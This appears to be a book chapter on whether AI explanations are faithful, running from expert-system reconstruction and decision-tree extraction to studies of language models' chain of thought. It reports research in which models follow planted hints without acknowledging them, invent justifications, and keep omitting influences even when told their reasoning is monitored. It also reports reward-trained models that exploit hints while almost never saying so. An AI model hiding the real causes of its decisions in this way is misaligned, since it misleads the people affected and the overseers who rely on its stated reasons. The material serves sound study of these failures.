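Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that most explanation facilities suited the engineers who maintained a system better than its users, because they offered little more than a trace of detailed steps. They proposed that a separate problem-solving process build the explanation. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguished the line of reasoning, which the expert system follows, from the line of explanation, which the separate process constructs. That process takes some elements of the original reasoning and looks for "plausible connections" between them, using other knowledge where it helps.

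The two lines can differ a great deal. Wick suggests that if the system's strategy is too complicated for a user, the explanation could substitute one that is easier to understand. In *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, Kühn and Birk describe a tool of this kind that they built, which explains factory plans without using the trace of the program that made them.

Wick defends this approach by arguing that human experts reconstruct their explanations too. They remember only part of how they solved a problem, so when asked, they fill the gaps with related knowledge, such as material from textbooks. He thinks this freedom may be one reason human explanations are so good. Reconstruction can also be useful in itself, because trying to justify a rule that a system learned from experience may reveal exceptions that the learning process missed.

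These are good arguments for explanations that teach people about a subject or show that a conclusion has support, but they don't make a reconstruction faithful. If an engine refused a household's claim because of an obscure rule about missing documents, and the household's income was also over the limit, a reconstructive explainer might cite the income rule because it is easier to understand. That explanation would justify the refusal but misstate its cause.

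Post-hoc explanations are older than language models. Researchers once recommended them for expert systems, which ran on explicit rules. An engineer could compare an expert system's explanation with its rule trace, but a neural network has no rule trace to use for this comparison.

### Extracting rules from a network

One way to get rules for a neural network is to train a decision tree to imitate it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an influential method called VIPER for networks that control something step by step, such as a paddle in a video game. Such a network is a policy, a function that takes the current state and returns an action. VIPER works in rounds:

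1. The network plays, and VIPER records each state together with the network's action.
2. VIPER draws a training sample from these records, favouring states in which a bad action would be costly.
3. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to the sample.
4. The tree plays, and VIPER records what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches. It adds these records to the old ones and returns to step 2.

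In VIPER, the tree has to play because its mistakes lead it into situations the network never reaches, and it needs examples of how to act there. After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

The weight of a state $s$ in step 2 is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the future reward if the network keeps control from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the future reward if action $a$ comes first and the network then takes over. The difference is the cost of the worst possible action. If a claims agent opens two documents in a different order, nothing is lost, but a wrong refusal can cost a household its food, so the states where the agent decides a claim would get more weight.

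Bastani and colleagues show why counting all disagreements equally would be a mistake. In an artificial task of length $T$, they compare two policies with the network. One disagrees on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer, but it earns nothing because it errs at the one step that matters. The other disagrees on a substantial share of steps and still earns within one point of the maximum reward, $T$. With the weights, VIPER produced trees of fewer than 1,000 nodes that performed perfectly in two versions of the game Pong and in the task of balancing a pole on a cart.

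*MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER to several agents acting at once. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires, and optimised a tree directly, with no network to imitate. According to *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a rival method, VIPER is limited to tasks with few input features. In Pong, for instance, Bastani and colleagues gave the tree a symbolic description of the game instead of the pixels. A file of letters and pay slips would need a similar conversion before a tree could use it.

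### How closely do the rules match the network?

The usual measure is fidelity, the share of test states in which the tree and the network choose the same action:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{states with the same action}}{\text{all test states}}$$

Dmitruka and Freivalds' tree matched the network's preferred action in 78.3 per cent of test states. Their forest had almost a thousand times as many nodes but matched it in only 63.3 per cent, so a less readable model doesn't necessarily match the network more closely.

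A figure for single steps can give a misleading impression of whole runs. Suppose a tree matches an agent in 95 per cent of steps, and that the disagreements are independent. The chance that it matches in all 20 steps of a run is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The tree would therefore describe only about 36 per cent of whole runs correctly. At 78.3 per cent agreement per step, it would describe fewer than 1 per cent correctly. Matching 95 per cent of whole runs would take about 99.7 per cent agreement per step. These figures assume that disagreements are independent, which they probably aren't. If the disagreements all fell in the same few runs, the tree could match up to 95 per cent of runs completely, but if every run contained exactly one, it would match none.

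Errors that cluster in one group of cases cause a separate problem. Suppose an agency trains a tree on a neural agent's past decisions and gets one rule, "refuse if income exceeds the limit", which matches 95 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent could be the households with a caseworker's note urging refusal. The tree would then look like a good explanation overall but be wrong for the people who most needed to know about the note.

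High fidelity doesn't guarantee good performance either. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives examples from two Atari games. In one, a simple statistical model matched the network's actions 82.9 per cent of the time but played badly. In the other, a decision tree matched only 54.7 per cent of the network's actions but played slightly better than the network. The tree might be a good replacement for the network, even though it would be a poor explanation of it.

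If the agency deploys the tree, the tree makes the decisions, so its trace is faithful under the same conditions as any other rule trace, and its fidelity to the network no longer matters for explanation. If the network keeps making the decisions, the tree is a post-hoc approximation, and its path for a particular case may not be the network's reason even when both reach the same answer. Stan and colleagues also list "surrogate drift" among the known traps of extraction. If an agency retrained its network but kept the old tree, its explanations would describe the previous network.

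Replacing the network can reduce performance slightly or substantially. In the pruning study, the initial trees scored 488 against the network's 500 on the pole-balancing task, but only 5,023 against 8,898 on a simulated running robot. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* takes a middle course, using readable rules to choose among lower-level policies. Its trace faithfully shows why the agent switched to a particular policy, but not how that policy chooses each movement.

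The tetracycline problem also recurs in deployment, where it is harder to solve. Somebody knew why young children shouldn't take tetracycline, even if MYCIN had no record of the reason. A threshold in an extracted tree is there because it helped the tree copy a network, and there may be no expert to ask and no derivation to record.

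## Are a language model's stated reasons the ones that moved it?

A neural network has no rules to print, but if it is a language model, people can ask it why it acted. If a language model had decided the household's claim without a rule engine, it might cite the income whether or not the caseworker's note had affected its decision.

### How does a model produce its reasons?

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on all the text so far, and the software that runs the model picks one. The chosen token joins the text and the next step begins. Explanations come about in the same way as any other text. If $x$ is the claim file and the instructions, $a$ is the decision, and $e$ is an explanation of $n$ tokens given afterwards, then

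$$p(e \mid x, a) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(e_t \mid x, a, e_{<t})$$

The model generates each token of its explanation from the file, the decision and the explanation so far. Nothing in this process checks the explanation against the computation that led to the decision. The explanation may still be accurate, but people often explain a refused benefit by citing income, so the model is likely to write a sentence about income whatever the real cause was.

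*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a similar reason to doubt a model's stated reasons. A model explains its answer through the same process that produced it, without access to information about that process, so genuine introspection is unlikely. The paper also notes that a model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input. A household that asked twice about the same decision might therefore get two different reasons.

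Chain of thought differs from an explanation given afterwards because the model writes it before it acts. The reasoning $r$ becomes part of the text on which the decision depends:

$$r \sim p(r \mid x), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid x, r)$$

The reasoning can therefore influence the decision, which a later explanation cannot do. But the decision also depends directly on $x$. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats this direct route as a shortcut, and counts reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written reasoning. The caseworker's note could take either route:

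```
note ──> written reasoning ──> refusal
note ────────────────────────> refusal
```

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily cause its answer just because the model writes the reasoning first. For example, it may already be settled that the model will refuse before it writes anything. They also accept that reasoning produced after the conclusion was settled can be faithful, although it can go wrong in more ways.

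Models sometimes give much the same reasoning for opposite answers, and such reasoning can't explain why a model chose one answer over the other. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' responses to the same question under two test conditions. When a model reversed its answer, its step-by-step reasoning was 96 per cent as similar across the two conditions as when the answer stayed the same, and only the closing statement about what had decided the answer changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

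### The hint test

Researchers look for the shortcut by planting a cue and seeing whether the model mentions it. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the one the cue suggested.
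4. Read the model's reasoning in those cases and check whether it acknowledges the cue.

The result is a share of the cases in which the cue made a difference:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{cases where the reasoning acknowledges the cue}}{\text{cases where the cue changed the answer}}$$

To test the caseworker's note, the agency would run the claim again without it. If the agent grants the claim without the note and refuses it with the note, the note made a difference, and reasoning that cites only the income leaves out a cause. This is true even if the note worked by changing how the agent read the pay slip. Because a model's output can vary by chance, the agency should repeat both runs several times before drawing a conclusion.

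The test is much less informative if the agent refuses the claim either way. An income of 5,200 dollars is enough for a refusal, so removing the note might change nothing even if the note alone would also have been enough. Standard hint tests discard such cases, but a cue can still affect them. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model gave the cued answer to 37 of 100 questions before seeing the cue. Adding the cue still sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the answer, so the model apparently relied less on its written reasoning to reach the same answer.

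The agency could remove the other possible cause by replacing the pay slip with a plain statement that the household earns 2,600 dollars a month, then run the claim with and without the note. If the agent refused only when the note was present, the agency would know that the note can cause a refusal by itself. It still wouldn't know whether the note caused the refusal in the original run, where the income figure was wrong.

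### How often do models mention the cue?

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. These features influenced the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their chain of thought.

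Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) extended the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. According to Young's account of *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Models that had learned to exploit hints more often through reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

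Young repeated the six-hint test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for others to run. The models answered 498 questions with and without hints, in 41,832 runs. The five hints that consisted of added text changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained very little of the difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

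DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8 per cent of the time in Young's study, almost twice the 39 per cent in the earlier one. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model's provider may have updated it, and the new criterion for acknowledgement was broader. The first reason matters to anyone applying these rates to a real agent, because caseworkers do not write their notes to be easy for a model to mention.

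### Mentioning a cue and depending on it

In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) examined the effect of the criterion by applying three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning. A set of 38 search patterns, which looked for phrases such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4 per cent of them. The rate rose to 82.6 per cent when a panel of three language models also read the cases that the patterns had missed. The third classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the hint had served as a reason for the answer in 69.7 per cent.

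The gap was much larger for some hints than for others:

| What the hint told the model | Patterns and panel (per cent) | Claude Sonnet 4 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| An expert favours this answer | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| The model chose this answer before | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Data attached to the question marks this answer as correct | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6 | 77.7 |
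| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 88.4 | 79.4 |

The caseworker's note is most like the expert's opinion. Depending on the classifier, an agent's reasoning would count as acknowledging such a cue almost always or only about half the time.

Most of the disagreement comes from cases where the model mentions the professor's answer in its reasoning, writes that it has analysed the problem itself, and arrives at the professor's answer. This reasoning counts as faithful under the search patterns because it mentions the hint, but Claude Sonnet 4 classifies it as unfaithful because it doesn't present the hint as a reason. For the expert hint, 883 cases passed the patterns and panel but failed with Claude Sonnet 4, while the reverse happened in only two.

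Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one is closer to faithfulness. In every case in the set, the model switched from its earlier answer to the one in the hint. If the hint caused that change, a claim to have reached the answer independently is misleading, even if the model also mentions the professor. A bare mention is still useful to the household because it alerts them to a note they might not have known about.

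The choice of classifier also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 with the patterns and panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. Young had no human judgments to compare with any of the classifiers. A single figure such as "39 per cent faithful" therefore means little without a description of how the researchers classified the text. Comparisons using the same classifier are somewhat safer, especially when a second classifier finds a difference in the same direction. In both the DeepSeek and Qwen families, for example, the newer model acknowledged hints more often than the older one with both classifiers.

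### When the cue comes from a tool

In these tests the hint is part of the question, whereas an agent would find the caseworker's note by opening a file. Where a hint appears can affect how faithfully a model reports its reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The researchers put the same information about the user's preferences, for instance that the user was conservative, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

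They then measured how often the reasoning behind answers that followed the preference stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the information came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The rate was also lower when the model had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when it read a summary. A second judge from another company gave higher rates for every model but reproduced the main findings.

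Gema and colleagues also calculate how often an influence goes unreported across all cases that contain a cue:

$$\text{unreported influence} = \text{share of answers that follow the cue} \times (1 - \text{share of those that report it})$$

If agents followed half of all caseworkers' notes and reported this in 40 per cent of those decisions, they would fail to disclose the influence in three of every ten claims with a note (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3).

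Instructions helped only partly. Asking the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven of the 15 models. In one of the seven, Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mostly because unreported influence from messages rose, so the change was hardly an improvement. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by no more than 7 points in any model.

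Unlike the refused claim, the experiment involved a user's political leaning rather than an official's recommendation, and a model may treat the two differently. The researchers also wrote the tool call into the transcript, so the models never chose to open anything. The finding still suggests that rates from ordinary hint tests may be too optimistic for agents, which get much of their information through tools.

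### What the reasoning contains and the letter omits

The household will usually see only the refusal letter, while the chain of thought stays with the agency or the company that runs the model. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two kinds of text in 10,506 cases where the same 12 models had followed a misleading hint:

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases (per cent) |
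|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4 |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4 |
| Answer only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 11.8 |

The answer format explains much of the apparently widespread concealment in the first row. The prompt asked the model to select one option, and in most of the cases from the models with the highest rates, the visible answer was a single letter such as "C", which left no room for reasons. Young also used simple keyword matching, and words on the list, such as "source" and "consistent", could easily turn up in long reasoning unrelated to the hint.

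A refusal letter has to contain reasons, so the cases in which the model gave reasons are more relevant. Young read more than 60 responses closely and found a few that described the hint vaguely, for example as "the given information" when the prompt had called it a stolen answer key. Others contained invented justifications. On one medical question, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the fact that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. The hint pointed to D, and the model chose D in its visible answer, explaining it with a mechanism about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the reasoning.

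A refusal letter could go wrong in the same way if the agent's reasoning relied on the caseworker's note. Young's examples show that this can happen but not how often, because the study counted keywords rather than invented reasons. For someone investigating a refusal, the chain of thought is still a better place to look than the letter, because when the answer mentioned a hint, the chain of thought almost always did too.

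### Changing the reasoning to see whether the decision changes

Unlike a hint test, which changes the model's input, an intervention test changes the model's written reasoning to find out whether its decision depends on that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues tried several versions on a 175-billion-parameter model. In one, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. In another, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue.

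In one of their questions, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four. In its original reasoning, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2 per cent, which was one of the options. When the 24 per cent in that reasoning was changed to 20, the model continued from the mistake, got 6 per cent and picked a different option, so the written reasoning clearly affected the answer here.

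How much the written reasoning affected the answer depended on the task. On algebra problems, the answer with the full reasoning differed from the answer without it more than 60 per cent of the time. On three sets of science questions, this happened less than 10 per cent of the time. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its written reasoning when it cannot do the task otherwise. This would fit two of their other results, that smaller models often reasoned more faithfully and that models reasoned less faithfully on easier addition problems. Comparing an income with a limit is easy, so an agent's reasoning about it may have little effect on its decision.

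They also tested whether the reasoning helps only by giving the model more time to compute. Replacing it with rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy, so the words themselves seem to matter when reasoning improves the answer.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. On mathematics problems, this changed the answer 88 per cent of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini but only 9 per cent of the time for GPT-5.4. A model can depend on its written reasoning even when removing a single sentence rarely changes its answer. Kimi-K2.5 answered 2 per cent of the mathematics problems correctly without written reasoning and 96 per cent with it, but removing any one sentence changed the answer only about 1 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that the reasoning repeats information. If an agent states the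 household's income in two sentences, deleting either one leaves the figure in place.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates two questions that these tests can conflate. Removing steps tests whether the model needs its reasoning, while planting an error tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what the model writes next. For the refused claim, the second test would replace "the household is paid weekly" with "the household is paid every two weeks" and let the agent continue. If the agent then granted the claim, that sentence affected the decision. But the note could have caused the agent to write "weekly", and editing the sentence would not reveal that.

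### When the answer stays the same

An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret. In an audit from January 2026, *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reversed the logic of the first reasoning step in an agent built on GPT-4o and let the agent continue. A second model then scored how similar the new answer was to the original. The answer stayed essentially the same in 77 per cent of the audited traces, and Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning in those cases was theatre.

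It's unclear how many traces the 77 per cent is based on. The description of the experiment mentions 500 queries, but the discussion bases the figure on 30 traces, which would mean 23 unchanged answers. The paper also reports unchanged answers for 92 per cent of queries in general knowledge, 96 per cent in science and 20 per cent in mathematics. Rates that round to 92 and 96 per cent require at least 12 and 23 traces respectively, or 35 in total, so these figures can't all come from the same 30.

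A larger study would not fix the more serious problem, which is how Khanzadeh interprets the agents' corrections. In one example, the altered reasoning began by denying that humans cause global warming, but the agent still gave almost the same answer as before. Khanzadeh reports that the agents often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to their original view, and treats this as good for accuracy but disastrous for faithfulness. The judgment about faithfulness goes too far. If an agent writes that the planted premise is false and then reasons from the correct one, its text may accurately record how it reached the answer, including the correction. Only an agent that ignores the planted error without comment gives clear evidence that it bypassed its written reasoning.

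Researchers therefore need to read what the model wrote after the change. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) used a design that makes this fairly easy. The researchers checked by hand that the original reasoning was valid, then changed one number by at most three and let the model complete the text. A reader can see whether the model points out the wrong number or returns to the right one without mentioning the error.

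*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) alters a step in the model's reasoning and removes everything after it, so the model cannot correct the error in writing. Basu and Chakraborty summarise its main finding as a "reasoning horizon", a point 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the reasoning after which steps no longer influence the answer. If an agent's reasoning follows this pattern, its last few sentences would be the least informative about why it decided as it did, even though they often read like the conclusion of an argument.

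In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) look beyond the final answer. For each sentence in a model's reasoning, they compare the earlier steps it logically needs with those the model relied on when writing it. Unfaithfulness on this measure was only weakly or inconsistently linked to wrong answers, so a correct decision is poor evidence that the reasons given for it are faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead examines whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

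### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also examine the network's internal states, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that a model asked to explain an addition described the method children learn at school, although it had computed the sum differently. Checking the explanation could not have revealed this, because both the sum and the described method were correct.

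Young cites later work by Boppana and colleagues (2026), who trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal states) and found that models often commit to an answer early and then continue to write reasoning. Someone who reads only the text would take the later sentences for deliberation.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, try to follow the computation as the model writes. They use a technique called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in an internal state would affect the network's final layer, at that point in the text and later:

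$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, $L$ is the last layer, and the average is over a large body of ordinary text. Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$ and applying the network's usual output step gives a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to write. Researchers can then compare these words with those in the reasoning.

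Wang and colleagues applied the lens to pairs of faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same question. In the faithful examples, the internal states stayed close to words about the task, and words about checking grew more prominent towards the end. In the unfaithful ones, words about the task faded early and words about explaining and reporting became dominant. They trained a simple classifier on these patterns and tested it on five datasets.

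Balanced accuracy is the average of a method's success rates on faithful and unfaithful reasoning, so guessing would give 0.5. The classifier's balanced accuracy averaged 0.749 on one model and 0.737 on another, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best earlier methods. On the first model, a language model that judged only the written text averaged 0.575, not much better than guessing. This supports the view that internal states contain evidence about faithfulness that a reader of the text can't see.

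The classifier still gets about one case in four wrong. It learned from examples labelled faithful or unfaithful, so any mistakes in those labels will affect its results. If it flagged the reasoning behind the refused claim, the agency would have grounds to rerun the claim without the note, but not proof that the note had caused the refusal. The household could not run the classifier without access to the model's internal states, which companies that offer a model only as an online service don't usually provide.

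## Are stated reasons useful when they are not fully faithful?

Some researchers judge stated reasons by how well they help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which proposes training models on this principle, calls it the simulatability view. For example, if the household's adviser reads in the letter that the claim failed because of income, she might predict that the agent would have granted it at 2,600 dollars a month. She could test this by sending in a corrected file. The paper's own example is a model that accurately reports that it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". That would be a poor policy, but an auditor who knew about it could work out which harmless requests the model would refuse and which dangerous ones it would answer.

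### Measuring what an explanation adds

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns this view into a test. A reference model answers a question and explains its answer. Another language model, the predictor, is given the question, the answer and a slightly different question, and predicts how the reference model will answer the new question. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. Each prediction is then checked against the reference model's actual answer to the new question.

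The increase in the predictor's accuracy is the simulatability gain. A predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, so the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08 out of a possible 0.30. The normalised gain is therefore 0.27, which means the predictor makes 27 per cent fewer errors. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative value would mean that the explanations made predictions worse.

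The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Six datasets ask for a yes-or-no judgment about a short profile, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. The seventh contains dilemmas about which pedestrians should die in an accident. For the six profile datasets, the second question in each pair used a real record that differed from the first one in at most two features. Earlier studies often made up the second question, which could produce medically inconsistent patients.

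Explanations improved accuracy, averaged over five predictors, for all 18 models. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model, where accuracy rose from 65.7 to 69.5 per cent, to 36.5 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, where it rose from 70.4 to 81.2 per cent. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also compared the explanation in the visible answer with the chain of thought. The explanation was more useful for predicting later answers, perhaps because it was much shorter (135 words on average, against 722). This doesn't conflict with Young's finding that hints turn up mostly in the chain of thought, because predicting a model's next answer is a different task from finding an influence the model left out.

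### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

Without explanations, the predictors predicted too often that the reference model would change its answer. When it kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a different one 17 to 39 per cent of the time. With explanations, this fell to 12 to 20 per cent. Some of this improvement might occur just because an explanation makes the original answer look settled, whatever reasons it contains.

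To test this possibility, the researchers swapped each explanation for one in which a model from a different family explained why it had given the same answer to the same question. The table shows the normalised gain for the three strongest models in each family.

| Family of the reference model | With its own explanation (per cent) | With another family's explanation (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
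| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

A model's own explanation was the better guide in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage could come from a model drawing on its own chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason this way, also had a small advantage.

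Little of the gain in these figures depends on self-knowledge. The borrowed explanations delivered between 88 and 95 per cent of it, although they described a different model's decision. They probably work because most models weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways, so one model's reasons are a fair guess at another's. A large normalised gain is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. The few extra points gained from a model's own explanations are better evidence, because the similarity between models doesn't account for them.

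Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for self-knowledge in another way and found none. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each model learned from data about itself and, separately, from data about the other. Each was as predictable by the other as by itself. This experiment doesn't refute the earlier result, because it used yes-or-no predictions after special training, but it suggests that the advantage is fragile as well as small.

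### Explanations that misled every predictor

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also classes an explanation as highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. The rate was 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model and between 5.8 and 8.8 per cent for the commercial models. These rates may be somewhat too high, because they can include cases in which the predictors were already wrong before they read the explanation.

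In one of these cases, researchers gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, even though the principle still required the car to continue. The four men died in both versions, so the choices are consistent with deciding by gender rather than by the stated principle. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

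The models answered each question only once, so some reversals could be due to chance. To estimate this, the researchers ran two of the models repeatedly and calculated how well a predictor would do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. For Gemma 3 27B, that predictor would reach a normalised gain of 91 per cent, compared with 35 per cent from explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for only a small part of the shortfall in that model.

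Explanations were least useful on the dilemmas, where the average normalised gain was 6.0 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent on the diabetes questions. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was minus 30.4 per cent, so an observer would have done better to ignore its explanations. The researchers think explanations mislead mostly because models have trouble putting into words how they use the most relevant features. Concealed prejudice doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the task was to guess someone's income, misleading explanations were more common if the two profiles differed in education, but not if they differed in race or sex.

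None of these tasks gave a model an obvious incentive to misreport its reasons, and the researchers warn that their results may not carry over to situations that do. They also describe the measure as an average, so a household that receives a refusal can't use it to tell whether its own letter is misleading.

### People gained less than models did

All the predictors in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with 28 people as well. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. The normalised gain is about 5 per cent, less than half the lowest figure in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.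 Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Language models doing the same kind of task gained far more, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because the models first decided whether they could infer the answer, and an explanation may have led them to attempt more predictions. The models were also poor stand-ins for people. On the questions that people answered, the model's prediction matched the person's only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance on a yes-or-no question.

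The participants' notes help explain why they gained so little. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. They didn't help when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned, and some persuasive details led people to abandon a correct prediction. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth acknowledge that the study was too small to measure slight effects reliably, but it still gives us reason not to assume that an explanation that helps another model will help a claimant as much.

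### Treating a stated reason as a hypothesis

People who can rerun the model don't have to trust its explanation, because they can check a prediction that follows from it. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that automates this. One model finds odd behaviour in another model's responses, proposes a cause, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The investigator suspected that the parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled the model. After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses. In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because it had been instructed to reply with no other text. Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. Each investigation cost one or two dollars, which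 an agency could afford for a disputed claim.

A stated reason can be the starting hypothesis for such a test. If the adviser sends in the corrected file and the agent refuses again, the reason given in the letter was incomplete.

Training models to give reasons that pass these tests would be more convenient, but the results so far are mixed. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the explanations from their investigations, the models' new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the behaviour.

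### When a task is too hard to do without writing

Another argument for trusting chain of thought applies to difficult tasks. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may be unable to complete a long calculation before it starts to answer. If it succeeds only by writing down intermediate results, those results show part of how it reached the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, report that several studies support this argument. They accept that hard problems can require written steps, but reply that the same model may rely on its written reasoning in one task and not in another, so they want researchers to assess faithfulness task by task.

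The argument might apply to a claims agent if a household had three irregular wages and children who lived there half the time, but it would cover only the calculation. Following the recommendation in a caseworker's note is easy however complicated the finances are, so the agent could write out pages of necessary arithmetic and still refuse the claim because of the note.

Even on a hard task, the written reasoning may leave out part of how the model reached its answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can depend on its written reasoning without relying on it alone or writing down everything relevant. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites Dutta and colleagues (2024), who found models solving a problem by a shortcut and by the written steps at the same time, with the two routes converging in the later layers.

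Extra text may also help because of its length rather than its content. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which models solved problems they had previously failed after researchers added meaningless filler tokens. Lanham and colleagues had earlier found no benefit from adding rows of dots, but the later successes came particularly with models trained to use filler.

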